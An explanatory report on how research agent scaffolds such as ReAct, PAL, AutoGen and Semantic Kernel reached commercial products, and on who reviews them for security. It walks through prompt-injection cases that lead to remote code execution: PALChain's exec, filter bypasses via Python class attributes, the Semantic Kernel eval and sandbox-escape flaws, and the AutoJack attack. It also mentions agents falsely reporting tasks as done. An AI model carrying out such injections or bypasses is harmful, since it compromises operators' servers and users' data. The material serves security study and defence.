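# How research-prototype agent scaffolds reach commercial products, and who tests them for safety

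## What an agent scaffold is and what reviewing one would involve

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that lets the model plan, call tools and act. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text; it cannot open a file, run a program or send an email. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, carries out the action named in the reply, and puts the result into the next prompt. Coding assistants, browser agents and the agents that companies connect to their customer records all use some version of this loop.

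Researchers wrote many scaffolds to test an idea or to do well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). They released the code as a research prototype, which demonstrates something but comes with no promise that it is fit for real users. Companies then built products on the code, or on the idea behind it, and may have inherited any flaws. It is often hard to establish whether anyone looked for those flaws before release, because outsiders can't tell an unpublished review from a missing one.

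Usage of the word "scaffold" varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "agent harness" as synonyms. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product that contains it, though it describes the two words as nearly interchangeable in practice. An agent framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a reusable library from which developers build scaffolds. The smallest scaffold in the *Harness Engineering* study, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python, and the largest production tools run to a million.

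### One turn of the loop

The standard example is the reason-and-act loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google proposed in *ReAct* (2022). They connected an existing language model, PaLM-540B, to a small Wikipedia interface without training it further. The scaffold accepted three actions: "search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returned the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and "finish" ended the task with an answer.

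The researchers put six worked examples into the prompt to show the model the format. One asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends (an orogeny is an episode of mountain building). In a live run, the scaffold would send the model this question. The model would return a "thought", saying that it needs to find the eastern sector first, and an action, Search[Colorado orogeny]. The scaffold's code would extract the action and its argument and send the request to Wikipedia, which would return a short passage about mountain building in Colorado that doesn't mention an eastern sector. The scaffold would add the passage to the text so far, under the label "observation", and call the model again.

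On the next turn, the model outputs a request to look up "eastern sector" and gets back a sentence that mentions the High Plains. It then searches for the High Plains, but the term is ambiguous. A narrower search gives a rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, which the model returns as its final answer.

In the paper's notation, the model chooses its action *a*ₜ at step *t* from a context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the list of all observations and actions up to that point. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action in *L*. It lengthens the context but doesn't affect the external environment, so no observation comes back.

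The reasoning helped more on some tasks than on others. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly below the 29.4% the model reached by reasoning without access to Wikipedia. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the reasoning caused the gains, and attributes them to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks. The loop still spread to other agents. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a plain version of the loop as their main control structure.

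The loop puts observations and instructions in the same text, and this is its important feature for safety. The observations often come from someone else, such as the writer of a web page, the sender of an email or a stranger filing a bug report. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues), a study of 221 flaws in 50 popular open-source agent applications, describes a case in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. One of its modules had the model translate a user's question into a database command, then ran the command. A user who told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and delete a table could get it to write the deletion command, which the module then ran. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-23751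 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, where entries usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10. Flaws in the study that let an attacker inject code averaged 9.24.

### What the scaffold decides

The model in the LlamaIndex case wrote a harmful command, but the scaffold ran it. Ordinary code written by a developer determines what happens next at several such points in the loop.

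The scaffold first parses the model's reply, turning text into a command. Models format their replies differently, so SWE-agent, a research agent from Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, has ten parsers. The same code controls what feedback the model receives on its actions. In one configuration of Agentless, a research tool from the University of Illinois, every request to edit a file gets the reply that the edit succeeded, and the tool collects the edits and applies them later. Rombaut treats this as a neat way to get structured output, and for a benchmark it is, but a product would need a good reason to report success regardless of the request.

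Tool permissions come next. A model can request any action, but only the actions that the scaffold recognises have any effect. In the ReAct experiments, the model could not have altered Wikipedia because the scaffold had no command for editing it. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, can do far more and has correspondingly more controls. Barbaste and colleagues describe written rules that allow a command, forbid it or send it for approval, and a second model that reviews the commands needing approval and refuses them if its own check times out.

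An agent's list of tools can also change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data through small server programs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents, 20 of which support MCP. Codex CLI rebuilds its tool list for every call to the model, so a newly connected server takes effect mid-session. An agent whose servers have changed since it was reviewed is therefore somewhat different from the one the reviewer tested.

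Many agents also run code, and the scaffold determines where. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Without one, a harmful command runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, and an attacker who controls the command has remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's computer. In the July 2026 releases that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI had sandboxes for all three major desktop operating systems, Claude Code had one that users had to switch on, and five of the eleven agents had none built in.

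Memory can cause problems later, because what a scaffold stores in one session can influence the next. Codex CLI lets a sub-agent write long-term notes unsupervised, while Gemini CLI puts proposed notes in an inbox for the user to approve. Stored documents carry the same risk. Shen and colleagues show how an attacker could put an internal network address in a website's sitemap. A LangChain component would then fetch a private page and save it in the agent's knowledge store, where later users could query it.

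A review would also cover access control, which determines who may give the agent a task and what each person may see or change. This has little to do with language models, and developers seem to neglect it for roughly that reason. Shen and colleagues counted 35 flaws in authentication and authorisation, and observed that many developers build core functions first and leave access control until later.

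### The two halves of a safety review

A safety review of an agent is a documented pre-release examination of what the agent can do wrong. Its two halves require different skills and often different people.

Security testers check whether an attacker can make the software do something its operator never authorised. They try malformed requests, look for file paths that escape their folder, call functions without logging in, and plant hostile text in pages the agent will read. Behavioural testers check what the agent does when the software works as designed. It may delete the wrong records, spend money nobody approved, or report a job as done when it is not. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) covers both safety and security failures. The company revised the taxonomy in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026)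 after a year of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

Behavioural tests of agents are harder to run than tests of chatbots. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A booking agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Results also vary between runs, so an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Similarly, an agent that avoids some harmful action in 99% of runs has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it in all of a hundred independent runs, and users of a popular product will reach that number very quickly. It is also not always obvious what counts as wrong. In one airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better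 for the customer.

A company can hardly rely on the model developer's tests to establish that a scaffold is secure. Of the 221 flaws that Shen and colleagues collected, three were in the component that calls the model, and those concerned configuration files and error handling. The user interface had 95 and the tools 68. By the study's definitions, an attacker could exploit about 63% of the flaws without involving the model, its prompts or its stored knowledge. The other 37% do involve those parts, and a model that resists prompt injection is useful there. But the most common cause across all 221 flaws, with 52 cases, was a scaffold that passed the model's output straight to a tool without checking it. A more resistant model makes that mistake harder to exploit but doesn't fix it. All these flaws were reported in open-source projects, so the proportions in closed products may differ.

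The argument is less clear-cut for behaviour, since the model makes the choices, but those choices depend on what the scaffold shows the model and lets it do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. With 50 tasks, that is one success against six, too few for the ratio to be reliable, and the benchmark measures skill rather than harm. Still, a model that fails at a harmful task in the tester's scaffold may succeed in someone else's. Staufer and colleagues argue more generally that safety-critical behaviour arises from planning, tools, memory and policies together, and Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

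### From research run to product

In their paper's ethics statement, the original researchers, Yao and colleagues, named the dangers of connecting a model to outside systems and explained how they had avoided them. They used two websites without private information, one of which was a research copy of a shopping site where the model could not make real purchases. They also asked other researchers to consider the risks before designing more extensive experiments.

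A research run typically has one user, inputs that the researchers chose, and a disposable machine. DARS-Agent, which explores several solutions to a programming problem in turn, wipes its container and replays its steps whenever it tries another branch, so a deleted file does no lasting harm. Under these conditions, adding a login page or an approval step would be wasted effort, and it would not raise the benchmark score. Mini-SWE-agent has no safety controls beyond limits on cost and number of steps, and Barbaste and colleagues note that its benchmark results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size.

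In a product, all three conditions change. Shen and colleagues assume that an agent running on a company's own server faces two kinds of attacker, neither of which is present in a benchmark run. One signs up as an ordinary user and sends any request the server will accept, including requests to undocumented functions. The other plants hostile content in web pages or files and waits for the agent to fetch them, without ever using the product. The machine also matters now, because it holds passwords, customer data and other people's sessions. The same scaffold code can therefore be adequate for the paper it came from and unsafe as a service.

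Code or ideas get from prototype to product by four routes:

- **Import as a dependency.** An integrator, meaning the developer who builds the product, installs the scaffold or framework as a package and relies on its upstream maintainer for fixes, which arrive only when the integrator updates.
- **Copying or forking.** A developer takes the source code and continues it separately, as the makers of DARS-Agent did with SWE-agent, tools included.
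- **Rebuilding from the paper.** Programmers read about a method and write their own version, as LangChain's contributors did with a technique in which the model answers questions by writing programs.
- **Commercialisation by the original team.** The researchers, or a company formed around their project, turn the prototype into a product themselves; OpenHands, a coding agent that began with researchers and now comes from the company All Hands AI, is an example.

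The first route gets the most attention from security specialists because package records make it traceable, but it is not always the main one. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven coding agents they studied imports a general-purpose agent framework. The developers wrote their own loops and borrowed designs from one another, sometimes including the names of individual settings. Package lists don't show flaws in borrowed designs, and upstream updates won't remove them. For many commercial agents, the route is unknown. In Staufer and colleagues' index, 23 of the 30 agents are closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect their scaffolds to see where they came from.

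## From a paper on program-writing models to a flaw in LangChain

Public records cover one rebuilt prototype at almost every stage, from the first experiments to attacks on live web apps. The prototype began with *PAL* ("program-aided language models"), in which Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) at Carnegie Mellon University had a language model answer questions by writing short programs. LangChain's contributors turned the method into a component called PALChain, which developers could build into an app on a public server. Anyone who could type a question into such an app could try to make the server run commands of their choice.

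### A model that writes its sums as programs

Language models in 2022 could often break a word problem into the right steps and then get the arithmetic wrong. In PAL, the model writes the steps as Python code, and a Python interpreter, the software that runs such code, does the calculation. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, gives Olivia $23, has her buy five bagels at $3 each, and asks how much she has left. The model would write a program much like this one:

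```
cash = 23
spent = 5 * 3
answer = cash - spent
```

The interpreter multiplies, subtracts and returns 8. The model only has to work out which numbers to combine and how.

As in ReAct, the prompt includes a few worked examples to show the model the format. In the older "chain-of-thought" method, each example is a triple ⟨*x*, *t*, *y*⟩ of question, reasoning in words, and answer. PAL's examples are pairs ⟨*x*, *t*⟩, in which *t* can mix sentences with lines of code. They omit the answer because the interpreter will compute it.

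With Codex, an OpenAI model for code, PAL solved 72.0% of the GSM8K problems. Chain-of-thought solved 65.6% with the same model and 56.9% with the much larger PaLM-540B. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, PAL solved 61.2% and chain-of-thought with Codex solved 23.1%. On the original problems, PAL's score fell to 23.2% when the model had to work out the result of its program itself, without an interpreter. With these older models, nearly all the benefit came from running the code, so a developer could not leave that step out for safety without losing most of the benefit.

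All the test inputs were fixed benchmark questions, so there was no attacker to defend against. Gao and colleagues ran the programs in "a standard Python interpreter", and their account of the method and experiments doesn't discuss hostile input or a sandbox. An appendix argues that the approach is useful beyond benchmarks, and shows ChatGPT writing a program to count the letters in a word. In that example, the person who asks the question also runs the program on their own machine.

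The researchers released their code under the Apache 2.0 licence. The code's main function sends a question to the model and runs whatever program the model returns. The instructions, reproduced in the Ecosyste.ms software catalogue entry *PaL*, contain no security warning.

### The same step on a public server

LangChain offers ready-made "chains", fixed sequences of steps around calls to a model. Outside contributors wrote many of them. One chain, PALChain, had one function for maths questions and another for questions about coloured objects, two of the task types in the PAL paper. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, PALChain had a model translate a question in ordinary language into Python, then ran the code directly.

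On a public web app, any visitor can write a "maths question" that asks for an operating-system command first and a trivial sum second. The model will probably write code that does both. PALChain then passed the code to Python's exec function, which runs any text it receives as a program, with the same permissions as the app. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the examples of an attacker encrypting a database connected to such a maths app, or having the app return the database's contents. The attacker needs no more access than any other visitor and very little knowledge of programming.

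The flaw received the identifier CVE-2023-36258, which GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) dates to 3 July 2023. Wiz's *CVE-2023-36258* gives it a severity score of 9.8 and attributes it to a missing check between the model's output and `exec`. Shen and colleagues studied agent applications and found that the most common mistake was the same one, in which a scaffold passes model output straight to a tool.

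NVIDIA's red team and LangChain's own contributors had each already found that llm_math, LangChain's maths component, also allowed remote code execution. LangChain fixed the exploit found by NVIDIA's team in version 0.0.141. Yet OSV's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023), a record in a public vulnerability database, lists PALChain as vulnerable in version 0.0.194, so apparently nobody had applied the lesson from llm_math to PALChain.

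That record also appears to be a second entry for the PALChain flaw, and OSV's *GHSA-57fc-8q82-gfp3* (2023) a third, so a count of catalogue entries would count one mistake three times. The records also differ on which version fixed it. Wiz lists versions before 0.0.236 as vulnerable, while Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-36258 langchain* (2023) puts the limit at 0.0.247, so a team running version 0.0.240 could not tell from these records whether it was exposed. None of the records shows whether anyone checked how PALChain handled hostile input before LangChain accepted it.

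### Why the filters failed

LangChain's first fix was a filter between the model and the interpreter. It converted the program into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its parts, and searched the tree before the program ran. One setting rejected all import statements, which load extra modules into a Python program. Another rejected calls to four specific functions that run system commands or treat text as code.

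While this filter was still a proposal, a developer warned in *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023) that it would make attacks harder without removing the vulnerability, and that the longer-term solution was a proper sandbox. Less than two months later, Palo Alto Networks found a way around the filter. Python has a built-in function that loads a module when given its name as text. Calling it is not an import statement, and it was not one of the four forbidden functions. The company told LangChain on 1 September 2023, and LangChain added to the list of forbidden functions. The bypass became CVE-2023-44467, again with a score of 9.8 according to CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024).

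In February 2024, according to GCVE's *Langchain Experimental*, the catalogue added CVE-2024-27444 for code that got past the longer list as well. This time the code used standard attributes of Python objects, which can lead from a harmless object to its class and from there to other parts of the running program. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* lists this flaw, too, at 9.8.

Such a list contains names, but in a language like Python many different expressions can have the same harmful effect. Code can give a function a second name, reach it through another object, or assemble its name from pieces of text while the program runs, after the filter has finished reading. An attacker needs only one route that the list's writer failed to foresee, and every package installed on the server may add more routes. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* ("RCE" is remote code execution), Liu,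 Deng and colleagues (2023) used a third-party library to get around LlamaIndex's fix for its own flaw of this type.

It is also theoretically impossible for a filter to always tell, without running a program, whether the program would ever perform some forbidden action. For any program *P* that does not itself perform the action, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then performs it. The new program would perform the action if and only if *P* finishes, so a perfect filter could also tell whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. A real filter must therefore either let some harmful programs through or reject some harmless ones.

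Rejecting harmless programs can be sensible. A filter that accepted only numbers, assignments and basic arithmetic would handle the problem about Olivia's bagels, and a reviewer could check it in an afternoon. But it would also reject the loops and lists that PAL uses for coloured objects. A sandbox would allow them, and the developer would have to secure the sandbox rather than account for everything Python can express. Sandboxes can have flaws too. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier flaw in Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, that let code escape its container by overwriting a configuration file.

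### The move to langchain-experimental

LangChain took PALChain out of its main package after the first filter was added but before that filter was first bypassed. On 21 July 2023, LangChain's co-founder, Harrison Chase, copied PALChain and other components with CVE entries into a separate experimental package, noting "Zero changes to functionality" (*remove CVEs*, Chase, 2023). The old copies stayed in the main package for another week so that developers could switch.

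LangChain (2023) explained the move in a post titled "Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`". It wrote that the project had started out as highly experimental and that some of its uses raised security concerns. As the project matured, the team wanted a core package robust enough for production and a second package where it could keep moving fast. In an online discussion of the plan, LangChain added that the core package would be smaller and free of CVEs, and that contributors could offer experimental ideas without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code.

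The move was an improvement for developers who had never used PALChain. The developer who doubted the filter had learned of the flaw from an automatic GitHub alert, sent because one of their projects depended on LangChain. After the move, alerts about PALChain would go mainly to people who had chosen to install the experimental package. But for those who did use PALChain, the code ran exactly as before, under a new package name. The move also affected code that was already in applications. One person responded to LangChain's plan by saying that their team had an application using the SQL and pandas agents, which write and run code to query databases and tables, and asking how much disruption to expect.

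The day after Palo Alto Networks reported the bypass, LangChain put a warning on the package's page in PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. LangChain now warns there that parts of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox, and advises developers to take precautions and consult their security team before using it in production, in effect leaving the safety review to them.

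LangChain has since begun to retire the package. Its PyPI page describes it as "being sunset", and Ecosyste.ms lists its code repository as archived and no longer maintained, with the last change in May 2026. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted 68 forks of the repository and 105 stars (users' bookmarks), but these figures don't measure how many apps still use the package, or how many use PALChain in particular. Apps that still use the package probably won't get fixes for any flaws found in it later.

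### Testing the frameworks and the live apps

A flaw in a framework does no damage until someone builds an app on it and exposes the app to attackers. Liu and colleagues investigated both the frameworks and the exposed apps. To examine the frameworks, they wrote a tool called LLMSmith, which starts from the Python functions that run code or commands and traces the chain of callers back to a function intended for app developers. They then checked by hand whether a user's input could get from that function to the one that runs the code or command.

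They applied this to 11 frameworks and found 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. (Texts that cite the 2023 preprint, such as *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023), give an older count of 13 flaws in six frameworks.) An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt alone. PALChain's flaw was among the easier ones to exploit, since a plain request to run code could be enough for LangChain's components. PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about tables, was harder to exploit, partly because of an accidental protection. It wrapped each question in such a long template that the model often failed to follow the attack prompt. It also had a sandbox of sorts, which restricted the functions that code could call. The researchers got past both.

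The team searched GitHub for projects that used any of six vulnerable functions, including PALChain, and found 453 repositories. They looked through these for the addresses of running apps and discarded apps that were broken, closed to the public or free of the vulnerable code, which left 24. They then used keywords from the projects' descriptions, such as "data analysis" and "csv", to search for similar apps whose source code was not public, mostly in app directories. This gave another 27, for a total of 51.

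The researchers first asked for a simple sum to see if the app worked. They then asked for something that a model can't reliably work out by itself, such as a cryptographic hash of a random string, because models sometimes invent plausible output for code that never ran, which would look like a successful attack. Next they requested a harmless system command. If that failed, they tried wording that might get around the model's restrictions, or code that might get past a filter. Finally, they tested whether the server would connect to an outside machine and give that machine control of the server.

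The researchers succeeded against 17 of the 51 apps. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed SQL injection, an attack on its database. In 14 cases the researchers could take full control of the server, and in four of these they could obtain administrator rights. To show the risk to other users, they altered the code of a local copy of one app so that it secretly recorded the keys with which users pay for access to a model, while everything else worked as normal.

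| Outcome of the tests by Liu and colleagues | Open-source apps | Closed-source apps |
|---|---|---|
| App malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| App could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| App restricted what users could ask | 1 | 2 |
| App ran code with effective protection | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unknown obstacle | 1 | 5 |
| Database attack succeeded | 1 | 0 |
| Remote code execution succeeded | 13 | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** | **27** |

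The two apps with effective protection ran the model's code in the visitor's own browser, where it could not access the server. Liu and colleagues observe that few apps do this, perhaps because running code in the browser is slow to load and supports fewer libraries.

The 17 exploited apps out of 51 don't give a reliable estimate of how many such apps are vulnerable. Thirteen of the apps malfunctioned, and among the other 38 the share rises to 45%. But the researchers looked for apps that were likely to be vulnerable, and they chose the 24 open-source ones because they used a vulnerable function. A random selection might give a far lower figure. The gap between open-source apps (58% exploited) and closed-source ones (11%) is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues attribute it to attackers being able to read open code, which surely helps, but nine of the closed apps could not run code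 at all, compared with one of the open ones.

The study also doesn't give the number of exploited apps that used PALChain, and it withholds the apps' names, though it describes some of those it found vulnerable as commercial. So the route from Gao and colleagues' paper to a particular commercial product remains unproven. The PALChain case does show how running a model's code, which was harmless while researchers chose the questions, became remote code execution once strangers could write them. Measuring how often this happens in commercial products would require testing a sample of products not chosen for their likely flaws.

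## AutoGen and other research frameworks that became product foundations

Researchers at Microsoft and three universities published AutoGen in 2023. Unlike PALChain, which was one component of a larger library, AutoGen is a whole framework for building agents. It has reached products because developers imported it, some of its creators forked it, and Microsoft rebuilt its main ideas in a successor meant for production. In 2026, Microsoft's security researchers found ways for an attacker to run programs through AutoGen Studio, AutoGen's visual interface, and through Semantic Kernel, which Microsoft had combined with AutoGen to make the successor.

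### Agents that write and run code for each other

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) proposed building applications from several agents that send each other messages. In the simplest arrangement, an "assistant" agent uses a language model to write a solution, often as a program, and a "user proxy" agent stands in for the person. The proxy can ask the person for input. If it gets none, it runs any code in the assistant's message and sends back the result. The agents reply to each other automatically until a stopping condition is met. A developer who wants the proxy to consult the person every time has to set its input mode to "ALWAYS".

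This is much the same loop as in ReAct, divided between two agents. On the ALFWorld household game, such a pair performed about as well as ReAct. Adding a third agent that reminded the others of obvious facts, such as having to pick up an object before examining it, improved results by about 15%. The framework also cut the core code of one existing application, which answers questions about supply chains, from over 430 lines to 100.

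The researchers used the supply-chain application to test a safety measure in which one agent writes code and a separate "safeguard" agent checks it before it runs. They compared this with a single agent doing both jobs on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate checker raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo. F1 combines the share of unsafe programs that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The safeguard is part of the supply-chain application, so developers who build something else with AutoGen must add their own. In a chess game, the researchers removed the agent that checked moves against the rules and only told the players to make legal moves. Illegal moves then disrupted the games, which slightly supports enforcing limits in the scaffold rather than in the prompt.

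Wu and colleagues described the work as still in its "early experimental stages". Their ethics statement warned that agents could do damage by changing outside systems, for instance by installing packages, and asked developers to provide safeguards. AutoGen's FAQ on responsible AI is stricter. It limits the intended use to research and rules out "downstream applications without additional detailed evaluation" of robustness, safety issues and possible harm, which leaves the safety review to the integrator. The FAQ of another library, os1, contains nearly the same paragraph with the name changed. It is unclear whether os1's developers also copied any code.

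### AutoGen Studio and the first products

Microsoft has given two dates for AutoGen's release. *Introducing AutoGen Studio*, the launch post for AutoGen's visual interface, gives September 2023. A January handout by Microsoft Research (2025), apparently for the World Economic Forum, gives October 2023. By May 2024, developers had downloaded the Python package 890,000 times.

AutoGen Studio lets people assemble teams of agents on screen with little or no programming. It grew out of a prototype that Microsoft researchers built in October 2023. People downloaded early versions about 154,000 times between January and May 2024, and Microsoft announced version 0.1.0 around June. Dibia and colleagues presented it at an academic conference that November (*AutoGen Studio*, 2024).

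In the launch post, Microsoft wrote that the tool was not ready for production because it did not focus on authentication and other necessary security measures. In the same post, it explained how to export a finished workflow, wrap it in a container and deploy it on Azure. It also described the early users as people who could install the tool but had limited programming skills. Such users can probably manage the export but are much less likely to be able to add a secure login system.

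Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio* documentation describes the software as a research prototype "not meant to be used in a production environment". It lists in unusually specific terms what has not been implemented, including rigorous tests for jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and checks that the model can reach only data the end user may see. It tells developers to build production applications on the AutoGen framework instead and add the security features themselves.

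Microsoft was also promoting the framework to businesses. The handout presents automating business processes as a key use for teams of agents. By November 2024, the company was using AutoGen in its own products, according to Marc Sweet, a Microsoft employee who introduced himself as one of the architects of AutoGen 0.4. In a comment under an article by Saplin (2024), *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*, he wrote that it was "underlying agent systems in multiple 1p [first-party] products". He didn't name the products or mention any review.

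IBM's *What is AutoGen?* quotes a vice-president of the drug company Novo Nordisk, who said that AutoGen was helping the firm develop a "production-ready" multi-agent framework. Microsoft used AutoGen to build the Multi-Agent Custom Automation Engine, a template that companies can adapt to their own processes. In the template's FAQ, *Multi-Agent-Custom-Automation-Engine*, Microsoft restricts it to proofs of concept and advises against production use without thorough review. This warning is in addition to the one for AutoGen itself.

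### The AG2 fork

On 11 November 2024, AG2 announced that it was "evolving AutoGen into AG2" under a new organisation with open governance. Its administrators were Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, who both co-wrote the original AutoGen paper. Developers could install AG2 from PyPI as "pyautogen", "autogen" or "ag2", so the package called "autogen" did not come from Microsoft.

Sweet complained that the fork was presenting itself as Microsoft's official project. Gagan Bansal, the paper's second author and still a Microsoft employee, objected that only some of the initial creators had left. Because of the fork, a company that reports using AutoGen may depend on either of two upstream maintainers, and when one fixes a flaw in the shared code, the other has to notice and make the same fix.

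In an undated comparison, AG2 says its software has developed from a research library into a "production-grade" system, with saved state, monitoring and a visual editor where teams can set guardrails. It promises full backward compatibility, so customers need not rewrite their AutoGen applications. A fork that keeps old applications working will also tend to keep the behaviour they rely on, including any unsafe defaults. AG2 claims that its tools cut debugging time by 50–70%, but it gives no comparable figure for security and describes no test of its agents under attack. On the package's PyPI page, AG2 lists volunteers from several organisations as the maintainers.

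Microsoft redesigned its own version and presented it in Microsoft Research's *AutoGen v0.4* on 14 January 2025. In the November comments, Sweet had denied that AutoGen would pass to community maintenance and said that Microsoft's investment was growing. The project's later front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, describes the framework as in "maintenance mode", with no new features, and "community managed going forward". Integrators who had relied on Sweet's assurance then had to migrate or depend on volunteers for fixes.

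### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft recommends Microsoft Agent Framework to them as the successor. Microsoft (2025) announced it on 1 October as a combination of AutoGen's methods for coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for connecting models to business software. In the announcement, Microsoft rated AutoGen's "enterprise readiness" as "Minimal", but also wrote that many customers were already using AutoGen or Semantic Kernel in production.

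Some of the new features address dangers that Wu and colleagues had raised. A developer can mark a tool as requiring human approval, and the framework then pauses for that approval before using it. Tools that the developer doesn't mark run without approval, and AutoGen's assistant became a "ChatAgent", which by default keeps calling tools until it has a result. The framework can also record every action and tool call. Experimental features go into a separate, labelled package, as LangChain chose to do in 2023.

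Microsoft named more than a dozen organisations in the announcement, at various stages of adoption. KPMG was building a system for audit work, Commerzbank was running a pilot in customer support, and Fractal said its commercial platform, Cogentiq, used the framework to coordinate agents.

On 19 February, Microsoft (2026) followed with a release candidate that it described as stable and feature-complete. On 3 April, Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 as ready for production, after "months of feedback, hardening, and real-world validation". Of AutoGen's descendants, this is the one whose team most plausibly hardened the code before offering it for commercial use. The framework is free, and Microsoft also hosts agents built with it on its cloud platform, Foundry.

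The claim is hard to assess because Microsoft doesn't explain in the release post what "hardening" involved, who did it or what they found. The word could refer to reliability as much as to security. Outsiders can test the code, as the security company Check Point has done with AutoGen and Agent Framework, but such tests don't reveal what Microsoft examined before release.

### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

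Microsoft had credited Semantic Kernel with bringing "trust and stability" to its combination with AutoGen. In 2026, Microsoft researchers disclosed two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, each of which could allow remote code execution through prompt injection.

Microsoft (2026) published its record of the first, CVE-2026-26030, on 10 March. In a post that May, Microsoft (2026) demonstrated it on an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function with the city "Paris". Semantic Kernel then writes a one-line Python function to select the matching records:

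```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

It runs this line with `eval`, which runs text as code. The framework inserted the city's name without making it safe first. An attacker who gets the model to pass on a city name containing a quotation mark can end the name early and add code after it.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and written a filter much like the one LangChain put around PALChain. It accepted only a single expression of this form, checked it for a list of dangerous names, and ran it with Python's built-in functions removed. Microsoft's researchers bypassed the filter by going through Python's classes, much as an attack on LangChain's filter had done two years earlier. The names they needed were not on the list, and their attack did not use the built-in functions.

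The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, instead permits only comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a few safe functions, and still forbids some attributes as a precaution. PAL could not have worked with a filter this strict, but an agent needs very little code to choose hotels by city. Only agents that used the in-memory data store with its default search settings were vulnerable, and the attacker also needed a way to influence what the agent read. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* recommends that teams unable to upgrade at once keep that data store out of production.

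The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in a Semantic Kernel plugin that runs an agent's Python code in a cloud sandbox. Helper functions on the host machine, where the agent itself runs, move files in and out of the sandbox. In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool for the model, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save a file.

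An attacker could inject one instruction to make the agent write a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it was harmless, and a second to make it download the script into the Windows Startup folder. The script would then run the next time the user signed in. The sandbox worked as intended, but the agent had been given a way to copy files out of it. Microsoft removed the label in version 1.71.0 and added checks on the paths where developers' own code may save files.

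Both flaws were in Semantic Kernel, which Microsoft had presented as the stable partner, so a framework's research origin doesn't reliably predict where dangerous code will be. Its successor, Agent Framework 1.0, had been out for a month by the time of the May post. Microsoft listed the affected versions of Semantic Kernel but did not discuss whether Agent Framework had reused either piece of flawed code.

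### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio. Shaked Ilan and the Microsoft Defender security research team had found that a web page could run programs on a developer's computer if an agent on that computer opened the page. The attack combined three weaknesses in the part of AutoGen Studio that starts MCP servers. Microsoft considered each "a reasonable shortcut in a research-grade prototype".

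- **Trust in the local machine.** AutoGen Studio accepted connections only if their stated origin was localhost, the name by which a computer refers to itself.
- **A missing login check.** The code that checks logins skipped the MCP addresses, because the developers expected the MCP code to do its own check. Nobody had written that check, so a developer who switched on login protected the rest of the application but not this part.
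- **A command in the address.** An agent often uses an MCP server by starting a small program on the same machine. AutoGen Studio took the command for starting it from the web address of the request, and would run any program named there.

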